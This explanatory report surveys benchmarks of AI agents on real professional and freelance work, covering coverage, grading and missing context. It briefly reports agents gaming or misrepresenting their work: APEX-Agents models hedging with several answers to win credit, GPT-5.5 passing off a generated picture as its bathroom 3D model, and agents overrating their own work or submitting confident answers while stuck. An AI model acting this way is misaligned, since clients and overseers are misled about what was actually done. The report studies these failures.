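| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, but using it would have slowed the expert down. With one attempt, a model saves time only if its win rate exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed. Even if every deliverable were good enough and the model took no time to produce it, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each one, so the work would go at most 3.7 times faster.

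The calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. It assumes the expert starts again after every loss, although nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable, and it ignores that firms review human work too. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and in some occupations a single one could cancel the savings from hundreds of tasks.

### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks exclude physical work and work that needs extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced workers know but have never written down), personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task is "one-shot", meaning the model gets one request and can't ask a question or respond to comments. They also describe their 44 occupations, with 30 tasks each, as a limited initial selection of knowledge work. OpenAI planned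 to add more industries and interactive workflows, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

The requests are also unusually complete, and the team tested how much this mattered. They shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts rated GPT-5's deliverables from the shortened prompts worse than those from the full prompts. The model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

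This was a fairly mild test, because the reference files were still attached. In the sales example, this would be like deleting the instruction to exclude returns but leaving both spreadsheets in the folder. Other benchmarks go further and make an agent search through a company's files. The experiment also covered only one model, now old, on an early version of the tasks. A professional given the same short prompt might have done worse too. Still, the experiment shows that the writer of a full prompt has already done some of the work.

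It is less clear how much of this work a colleague would normally do. Experts rated 89% of the GDPval requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in practice, and only 3% as overspecified. So professionals may receive detailed instructions more often than the messy version of the sales analysis suggests. But experts chose which requests to submit and reviewers chose which to keep, and the reviewers would probably have rejected a vague two-line message from a director.

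### What a win-or-tie rate of 80% would mean

If a model has a win-or-tie rate of 80% on the open set, a grader judged its deliverable at least as good as one professional's in 80 of every 100 comparisons. That rate covers only the sampled deliverables, not the rest of an occupation's work, which includes everything that the digital filter and the exclusions removed.

A model can score 80% while matching professionals on far less than 80% of the working hours in the sampled tasks. If eight of ten tasks take two hours each and the other two take twenty hours each, a model that matches the professional on only the eight short tasks scores 80%, but those tasks account for 16 of the 56 hours, or 29%. The example is exaggerated, but Patwardhan and colleagues did find that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

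The rate can also make a model look worse than it is. If two equally good professionals competed and ties were rare, each would score about 50%. A model that scored 80% would therefore usually produce better deliverables than the professional, unless many of the 80 were ties. A reader might instead take 80% to mean that the model is four fifths as good as the professional.

Rates for single occupations need particular caution. Each occupation has five open tasks, so one task accounts for 20 percentage points of its score, and comparing the same task nine times doesn't make it more typical of the job. In an interview reproduced by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, drew the suitably limited conclusion that people in these jobs could use the models to "offload some of their work".

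### The occupations that benchmarks miss

GDPval is one of dozens of benchmarks, and most of the others started from a kind of software or a supply of ready-made problems. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market.

They built two classifications from O\*NET. One sorts work into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, and then into occupations and tasks. The other sorts it into 41 skills, such as getting information. GPT-5 read a sample of 10,288 benchmark tasks and assigned each to every category it involved. Two human annotators checked 90 examples and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The team then compared the number of benchmark tasks in each category with official figures on employment and pay.

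Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics (mostly programming), which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of work are also mostly digital but hardly appear. The team estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and makes up 0.7%. Management is also among the best-paid occupational groups, so the benchmarks underrepresent some highly paid work.

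Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weight each worker by how important a skill is to the job, and by that measure these two skills together account for less than 5% of employment. Benchmarks largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The 7.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the mismatch because it is a share of all American workers, including cooks and drivers, and programming must make up a larger share of digital work. Programming is also useful in other occupations, as the team acknowledges. Task counts are also a rough measure of effort, since one GDPval task may have taken more work to produce than a hundred automatically generated ones. Even after allowing for all this, legal work's 0.3% would still be far below its real share.

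Wang and colleagues also calculated coverage, the share of categories that a benchmark's tasks reach. GDPval covers 47.8% of the job families and 58.5% of the skills with only 220 tasks, and no other benchmark does better on either measure. SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, covers 13.0% and 17.1%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the job families. But a single task is enough for a category to count as covered, so a benchmark could cover every job family and still barely test most of them.

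The team suspects this pattern arises because benchmark authors prefer work that is easy to describe in words and check automatically. If so, the missing work is probably harder to specify and judge than the work in the benchmarks, and a system that does well on the tested half of the labour market may not do as well on the rest.

### Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a wider range of work without relying on human graders. They grouped occupations that use similar software and excluded sectors with little digital work, whereas OpenAI had ranked sectors and occupations by money. This gave them 55 fields, including small ones that a ranking by total wages would miss. More than 250 experts contributed, and the team asked them for past projects that had taken days or weeks. By June 2026 the team had 1,490 tasks, some of which used the same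 workflow with different inputs. It had released 150 and kept most of the others private so that developers couldn't train on them.

By the Agents' Last Exam team's classification, GDPval covers only 16 of the 55 fields. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of whole freelance projects on which agents at first scored far lower than on GDPval, covers 14. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, partly because its team devised the classification, but its coverage of some fields is thin. Among the 122 public tasks in the current version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* counts 19 each in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine, but only two in law and one in the social sciences. Law was also among the least covered fields in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

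The need for automatic grading also affects which tasks are selected. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, because a script can compare the maps and characters, but they would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because it has no objective target. GDPval can include more open briefs because an expert judges the result. Agents' Last Exam includes specialised design and engineering software that agents have to operate themselves, so it covers some work that GDPval leaves out.

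In June, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, passed 24.0% of the tasks, the highest pass rate in the paper. On 23 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% on the leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 43.4% each. Scripts scored the systems by comparing their results with hidden reference answers. Part of the rise comes from a change in the tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the archived board for an earlier set of 147 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% in the same scaffold, about 5 points lower than on the November board.

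A pass requires full credit, so a nearly correct deliverable fails. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit was 77.4%. In GDPval, a flawed deliverable can win if the professional's is worse. The 45.9% here and Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval in 2025 therefore don't indicate similar ability.

The paper's most striking result, an average pass rate below 1% on the hardest group of tasks, calls for similar caution. Sun and colleagues describe this group as the workflows on which most agents score zero, so a near-zero score is almost a condition for being in it. The overall pass rate is better evidence of what agents could do.

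The wider selection of work also exposed different weaknesses. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialised knowledge. Agents often improvised a script where a professional would have used the field's usual software. GPT-5's losses on GDPval, by contrast, came mainly from formatting. The comparison is loose because the models and grading methods differ, but a reader of the GDPval results alone might have concluded that models mainly needed better formatting.

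## What changes when context is supplied in advance

After choosing a task, a benchmark author has to turn it into something a stranger can complete. For the quarterly sales analysis, the author decides which figures the director wants, finds the files, leaves out last year's misleading price list, and asks for a one-page memo. At the company, the analyst would do all of this as part of the job.

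### Four things that may be missing

The goal may be unclear, as when the director asks only how the quarter went.

The evidence may exist but not be attached to the task. For example, the orders, price list and exchange rates might be somewhere in the company's systems, mixed with old versions and unrelated files.

Some knowledge may be only in a colleague's head. If nobody wrote down why finance and sales book returns in different months, the analyst can't find the reason by searching and has to ask.

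Feedback, such as finance's corrections or the director's request for a new version, comes only once there is something to react to.

A test can supply some kinds of context and withhold others. GDPval's shortened prompts, for instance, made the goal less clear but left the evidence attached. These choices can bias results in either direction. Supplying the goal, the evidence and what colleagues know makes a test easier than the job, but allowing no feedback makes it harder, because workers can usually correct a first attempt.

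### A company built before its tasks

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of how much it helps an agent to be given the evidence it needs. It reconstructs a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from records donated by a real company and rewritten so that none matches a real product or person. Each test fixes a version of the company's materials, a date and an employee "seat", which together determine what the agent can see and change. An agent in a quality control seat can see 775 files, few of which matter for any one task.

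Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, separately turned eight events from the company's history into tasks, then merged their versions into one set with 72 grading criteria. The tasks included auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life. For every task, each expert also picked the files they would give an agent, as benchmark authors usually do. They could only choose existing files, not summarise or rename them. They typically chose nine files, about 1% of what the quality-control employee could see.

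Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then attempted each task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection. The request, grading and computing budget were the same in all 192 runs.

| Result | Everything the employee could see | An expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read sufficient evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
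| Criteria passed once the agent had read it | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Criteria failed without reading it | 175 of 864 | 63 of 864 |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The selections raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points, but once agents had found the evidence, they did about equally well with the selections and with the full company's files. The extra files therefore seem to have lowered the pass rate mainly by making the right ones harder to find. Hua and Lian calculated that if agents had found the evidence in the full company's files as often as they did in the selections, they would have passed 78.4% of the criteria, slightly more than they passed with the selections.

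This suggests that a benchmark with attached files measures analysis reasonably well but leaves out the search for those files. A firm that can reliably give an agent the right files might therefore get results close to the benchmark's.

The near-identical pass rates call for some caution, though, because agents weren't randomly assigned to find the evidence. In the full company, they may have found it mainly for the easier criteria. If so, the 84.2% is inflated, and the clutter did some harm that the comparison doesn't show. Hua and Lian treat this comparison as descriptive only.

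Giving agents the files also narrowed the differences between them. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points in the full company but by only 7.7 with the selections, and Hua and Lian attribute this to Opus's skill at finding evidence. That skill isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol's access to evidence improved by 22.3 points with the selections, more than any other agent's, but its pass rate rose by only 6.9.

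Selecting files can also make a task harder, because someone who knows the answer can easily forget what a newcomer has to read. In a task about defending a validation, agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but the share of criteria they passed was 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that help a reader understand the evidence. In another task, one expert's first selection lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, which the expert had to add before the runs.

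Eight tasks from one company can support a claim about the direction of the gap, but not a precise claim about its size. Seven of the eight tasks favoured the selections, and dropping any one task left the gap between 6.4 and 11.8 points. But the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, and is itself approximate with so few tasks. Subtracting the 8.7-point gap from a GDPval score would therefore not give a reliable estimate of performance in a real office. A pharmaceutical company may also keep better records than most firms, so the gap could be larger elsewhere.

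Hua and Lian's evidence that scores depend on who builds the environment is also weaker than it looks. Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. But the largest difference, 13.3 points, came from the shelf-life task, for which both experts had picked the same seven files. With only six runs on each selection, that difference must be chance, and chance probably accounts for some of the others too.

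PharmaCo also tests only one of the four gaps. Each task came with a written request, and two other experts checked that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every criterion. The agent had no colleague to ask, and nothing in the company changed while it worked.

### Searching projects and workspaces

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (*APEX-Agents*, 2026) also created the files before the tasks, but for single projects instead of a whole company. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, with one expert playing the customer. Their emails, spreadsheets and drafts became the agent's environment, with an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and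 the earnings from financial statements of a particular date. The agent answers most tasks (422) with a message rather than a file, so the difficulty is more in finding and combining information than in polishing a deliverable.

At launch in January 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark from the same company, Mercor, that came with the sources attached. GPT-5 met 67.0% of the criteria on that benchmark and 32.9% on APEX-Agents, even though experts thought the earlier tasks would take a professional longer (2.7 hours on average, against 1.8). The whole drop can't be attributed to missing files, because the tasks and graders also differed, and experts had revised the APEX-Agents tasks after seeing how leading models answered them. The gap was much smaller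 at PharmaCo, where only the files changed, which also suggests that other differences matter, although the PharmaCo result comes from newer agents.

Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. In September, Mercor released a revised benchmark of 240 tasks, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). Gemini 4 Argon now leads with 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. Part of the rise comes from the revision, because the team clarified underspecified tasks. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and lists Qwen4 Max as the top scorer, at 59.1%.

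The revision was a response to what the team calls "scattergunning", in which a model gives several answers to a question that has only one. The original grader checked only whether the right answer was present, so hedged answers could get credit. But the instructions also barred agents from asking for clarification. If a task didn't say whether to use the median or the mean, giving both was a sensible way to flag the gap, and Bennett and colleagues accept that such an answer is arguably correct when the information is missing. In the new version, every task has one right answer, and hedged answers get no credit. Experts placed any missing convention somewhere in the project's messages or files, where the agent has to find it.

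Agents differed greatly in how often they looked for context. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although the instructions had told them to expect useful context there. Kimi K3 benefited more from searching than any other model did. As at PharmaCo, the agents could often use the evidence once they had it, so some of their failures came from not searching, a habit that developers can probably change.

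Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, built larger and messier environments. They simulated the workspaces of five people at an internet company, including a logistics manager and a software developer, with 20,476 files in total. Each of the 388 tasks has a map of the files it depends on. The graders check intermediate decisions as well as the result, such as whether the agent used the current version of a file rather than an obsolete one.

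In May 2026, the best combination of model and scaffold met nearly 60% of the criteria, and the average across combinations was 43.3%. Agents had most trouble understanding varied file types and tracing which file came from which. A person working with AI tools reached 80.7%, which is a fairer comparison than 100%. High scores are easier to get here than on APEX-Agents, where an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The scores also date from launch, and the rise in scores on APEX-Agents suggests that current agents would do better.

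### Asking a colleague

Vidgen and colleagues also surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. On average, respondents spent 13.5% of it on communications and 14.3% in meetings. Not all of this time goes to finding information, but a test that consists only of files leaves out activities that take up more than a quarter of these professionals' time.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark first published in 2024, was an early attempt to include co-workers in a test. Its agents work in a simulated software company with internal websites, code repositories and a chat system for messaging simulated colleagues. According to Tang and colleagues, the best agents completed only 24–30% of the tasks, but those results predate the current models. Hua and Lian point out that each task creates or resets its own environment and that the company contains only the systems and data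 its tasks need. Simulated colleagues in such a company can recall past events, such as an argument over returns last quarter, only if a task author has written them in.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, directly tested whether agents ask for missing information. They started with 300 coding and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without saying how fast a stop must be. Agents can question a simulated person, played by another language model, who supplies a missing detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant. The agent can't find the details elsewhere or realistically guess them, and it needs all of them to pass.

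The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given all the details and then when it could ask for them.

| Model | Database tasks, details supplied | Database tasks, had to ask | Coding tasks, details supplied | Coding tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
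| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The GPT models rarely noticed missing information and carried on with confident assumptions. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Many gaps became visible only during the work. On database tasks, Claude asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

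An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves:

ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The best score in the paper was Claude's 57.5% on database tasks.

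The drop in pass rates exaggerates how bad the agents were at asking. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps, it resolves all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also excluded gaps that a worker could fill with a sensible guess. In the sales analysis, choosing a convention for returns and stating it in the memo may well be better than interrupting the director. And most colleagues would respond to a vague question by asking what it meant, instead of calling it irrelevant.

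Agents can also learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model by rewarding useful questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and its questions improved even in the domain it hadn't trained on. Later models have improved a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 27.67%, in an early ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. A newer list from Scale Labs gives Muse Wonder 1.0 a score of 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra 65.32. The newer list doesn't label its measure, but it is probably the same one, which would suggest that the earlier failures reflected how the models were trained more than any lasting limit. Even so, the simulated person is always available and always right, whereas the analyst's colleagues in finance and sales would give her different answers about returns.

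### Working without feedback

A one-shot test can also underestimate how well an agent would perform at work, because it scores only the first submission. Reviews of AI-written code have the same flaw when the agent can't respond to comments.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday errands in messy workspaces. One task asks the agent to find a restaurant that suits every guest at a dinner and to name the files that settled the budget and timing. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email it has a private booking that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files, and they got the same grade as a recommendation for the unavailable restaurant. A user could probably have fixed most of those failures with one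 short message.

Other failures would take more than a short message to fix. Gemini 3 Flash met some but not all of the criteria in about a third of its runs on APEX-Agents, and the scores don't show how many of those results a reviewer could easily have corrected. Giving feedback also means doing some of the work. A reviewer who tells the agent that six weeks of northern orders are missing has done the hardest part of the sales analysis, so the improved memo no longer shows what the agent can do alone.

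Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, propose evaluating the person and the model together because, they argue, each affects the other so much during a long conversation that nobody can cleanly divide the credit. Their method breaks a complex task into subtasks, maps how these depend on one another and follows the conversation across them. To estimate how much of the model's output a person used, they compare it with the person's writing for similar meaning, shared words and matching numbers. They also measure how coherent the model's replies are and how far the information in them is from what the person already knows.

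Lepine and colleagues studied people using a model on a financial valuation task. People who used more of the model's material generally produced better work, but the benefit depended on how coherent the replies were, how many different subtasks they covered, and how far they strayed from what the person knew. The researchers conclude that a model that volunteers new ideas may make the work worse. Participants chose how much material to use, so stronger analysts may simply have been better at selecting what to keep. If the pattern is causal, though, extra turns don't automatically help, and a one-shot score could overstate what some people would achieve with the same model.

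## Testing whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

A benchmark can use work that clients have already paid for instead of invented tasks. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, launched the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents whole projects that freelancers have already completed. The best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of the projects, while the best model on GDPval at the time matched or beat professionals on nearly half of that benchmark's tasks.

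### 240 finished commissions

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers with verified accounts on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average. The freelancers sent in 550 projects. The team discarded unsuitable ones and added a few by other professionals, which left 240. It keeps 230 of these private so that developers can't train on them.

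Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable the professional produced. The projects cover 23 of the 64 kinds of work in Upwork's catalogue. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the most common.

The median project took 11.5 hours, according to the freelancers. The mean is higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects took hundreds. Prices are similarly uneven, with a median of $200, a mean of $633 and a total of $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues found that 275 ordinary Upwork jobs took about as long on average, so the projects are realistic in size.

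The projects are less representative in the types of work they cover. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would reveal little about progress. It also excludes most legal work, for privacy reasons, and anything evaluators couldn't view in a web browser, such as desktop software.

### What a reasonable client decides

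An evaluator reads the brief, examines the professional's deliverable and the agent's, and takes the role of a "reasonable client". The agent gets 1 point if the client would reject its deliverable, 2 if the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and 3 if it is also better overall. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get 2 or 3.

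Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, especially in design. They also told evaluators to overlook minor flaws or omissions in the agent's work if the professional's version had similar ones. People still do all the official judging, because an automated judge that CAIS built passed newer models two to three times as often as human evaluators did.

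The index also has an Elo score, for which evaluators compare two agents' deliverables and choose the one closer to being acceptable. This score can show progress among agents that fail nearly every project. The scale sets human professionals at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. When the index launched, Manus, a general-purpose agent, scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. By the Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time, although both agents failed more than 97% of the projects.

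Dollars earned is the total that the human professionals charged for the projects an agent completes. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. This measure depends heavily on a few expensive projects. An agent that completed only the most expensive one, which cost $22,500, would have earned 13 times as much as Manus. The name is slightly misleading, since a client who could get the same work from an agent for a few dollars would be unlikely to pay the freelancer's price.

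### Results from October 2025 to November 2026

The table combines figures from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*), and the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November scores come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

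| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

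Fable 5 first appeared with a rate of 16.1%, or 35 passes out of 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only those 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later rate of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators apparently judged the remaining projects and Fable 5 passed three more.

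Hinchcliffe, a technology analyst, took the November scores from comparisons that Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2. Anthropic has a stake in the results, though Hinchcliffe credits the underlying data to CAIS and Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

Scale AI gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. With 240 projects, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way for Fable 5 and 6 for Fable 5.2. Chance could easily explain the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, or of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, but not the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

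The best rate has doubled about every three months. That pace cannot last, since the rate would pass 100% in roughly four more months, and Hinchcliffe warns against extrapolating it. He also points out that a rate of 41.3% on these projects does not mean AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Fable 5.2 still has clear limits on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

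### Better models in a better setup

Test conditions were also much more favorable to the agents in mid-2026 than at launch. In the first round, agents that worked through a desktop had a default limit of one hour per session, while the projects had taken freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Each project had a budget of $30, but agents usually stopped long before reaching it, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate.

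Epoch AI's researchers suspected that these conditions hid some of what the models could do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the original environments had little of the relevant software installed. The desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. Agents without a desktop relied on a separate AI model to generate video, so their videos had that model's weaknesses, such as garbled text.

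According to Brand and Burnham, the index's developers then added software and considerably extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5. The model passed only nine projects, or 3.75%. Models of that generation evidently needed more than extra time and software.

For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's coding scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The budget rose to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

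CAIS also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. CAIS found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. CAIS did not report rerunning Opus 4.6 in the new setup, which would have helped separate the two. The models' contribution is clearer within the round, where Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same scaffold, software and critic, yet Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. Its larger budget may have helped, but most of the difference probably comes from the model.

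The newer setup is also more relevant to what agents can do at work, because a firm is unlikely to stop an agent after an hour if another hour might produce a usable result. But the budgets are large compared with the prices of some projects. An agent that spends the full $150 on a $200 commission saves the client only $50, and less if someone still has to check the result.

### Where the agents fail: redesigning an apartment

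One of the ten public projects is an apartment redesign. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The client wants three bathroom designs with a wall-hung toilet in a set position, and six furniture layouts for the apartment. According to Brand and Burnham, the project took the professional 22 hours.

For every bathroom design, the client wants at least three photorealistic images (including one from above), a board showing the materials, and the 3D model in two formats. Each furniture layout needs a floor plan with dimensions in feet and inches, although the scanned plan is metric. The designer must then choose one layout, draw separate plans for its lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes, and provide installation instructions for the toilet. The client also wants a clean technical drawing traced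 from the scan.

Many of these files depend on one another. If the agent misreads a wall's length in the scan, the error can spread to all six layouts and the lighting plan. The images also have to match the 3D model, or a builder working from the model will build a room that differs from the one in the images.

In CAIS's comparison, newer AI models drew more accurate floor plans and made more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. CAIS's critic agent was supposed to catch such fakes, so either it missed this one or the budget ran out first.

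Fable 5's apartment design, engagement ring redesign and animated advertisement for a tree-care company also fell short of what a client would accept. The ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts until one examined its crude prongs.

The failures at launch were often more basic. Mazeika and colleagues sorted evaluators' comments from roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several of these faults. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and in some architectural projects a house looked different from one view to the next.

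The early successes came mostly from projects that had less to coordinate or that agents could complete by writing code. Agents separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed Halloween advertisements, wrote reports and built an interactive map of happiness scores. A capable agent can still fail a whole project because of one part, much as in Kremer's formula, which multiplies the qualities of a product's components.

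### Why the same models score higher on GDPval

According to Brand and Burnham, the best win-or-tie rate on GDPval in February 2026 was 74%, while the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. The gap was nearly as large for GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the index at a medium setting.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
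| Source of the work | Past freelance projects | Tasks that experts based on their own work |
| Typical work | Design, video, 3D models, audio | Research and writing in 44 occupations |
| Typical deliverable | Several linked files, often in specialised formats | Office documents, PDFs or text |
| Mean human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What counts as success | As good as the professional's and acceptable to a client | A grader prefers it or calls a tie |
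| Graders | Trained evaluators and specialists, about 11 minutes each | People from the occupation, over an hour each |

The kind of work probably accounts for much of the gap. Language models are much better at text than at images, sound and 3D geometry, and many of the index's projects require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made and correct it. The index also excludes writing, which widens the gap. If writing had made up a fifth of the projects, an agent that completed half of the writing projects and 2.5% of the others would have scored 12%.

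File types also matter because an agent can produce a spreadsheet or a report with a few lines of code, but has to operate a video editor or a 3D program much as a person would. The launch setup made operating such programs especially difficult.

Within the index, CAIS found that agents did not do worse on projects that took people longer. The number of parts that have to fit together may matter more than how long the project takes.

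Each benchmark's pass standard is stricter than the other's in one way. Evaluators for the index should reject any deliverable with a critical flaw, whereas GDPval graders only compare it with the professional's version. But an acceptable deliverable that could pass on the index loses on GDPval if the grader slightly prefers the professional's, as happened with many of GPT-5's.

The grading does not clearly explain the gap either. A grader who spends 11 minutes checking an apartment design will notice a missing drawing but could easily overlook a wrong dimension, and such oversights would raise the agent's score.

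Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the 70-point gap can't measure how much harder a whole project is than a single task. Writing market reports and editing videos are both knowledge work, but in early 2026 an agent could often match a freelancer at writing reports and rarely at editing videos. Much of the gap would probably have remained even if both benchmarks had used tasks of the same length.

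### Projects without a client

The agents were instructed not to ask questions. They had no one to ask, because Mazeika and colleagues had excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. The researchers also excluded open-ended contracts, work on a client's live website or other services, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking.

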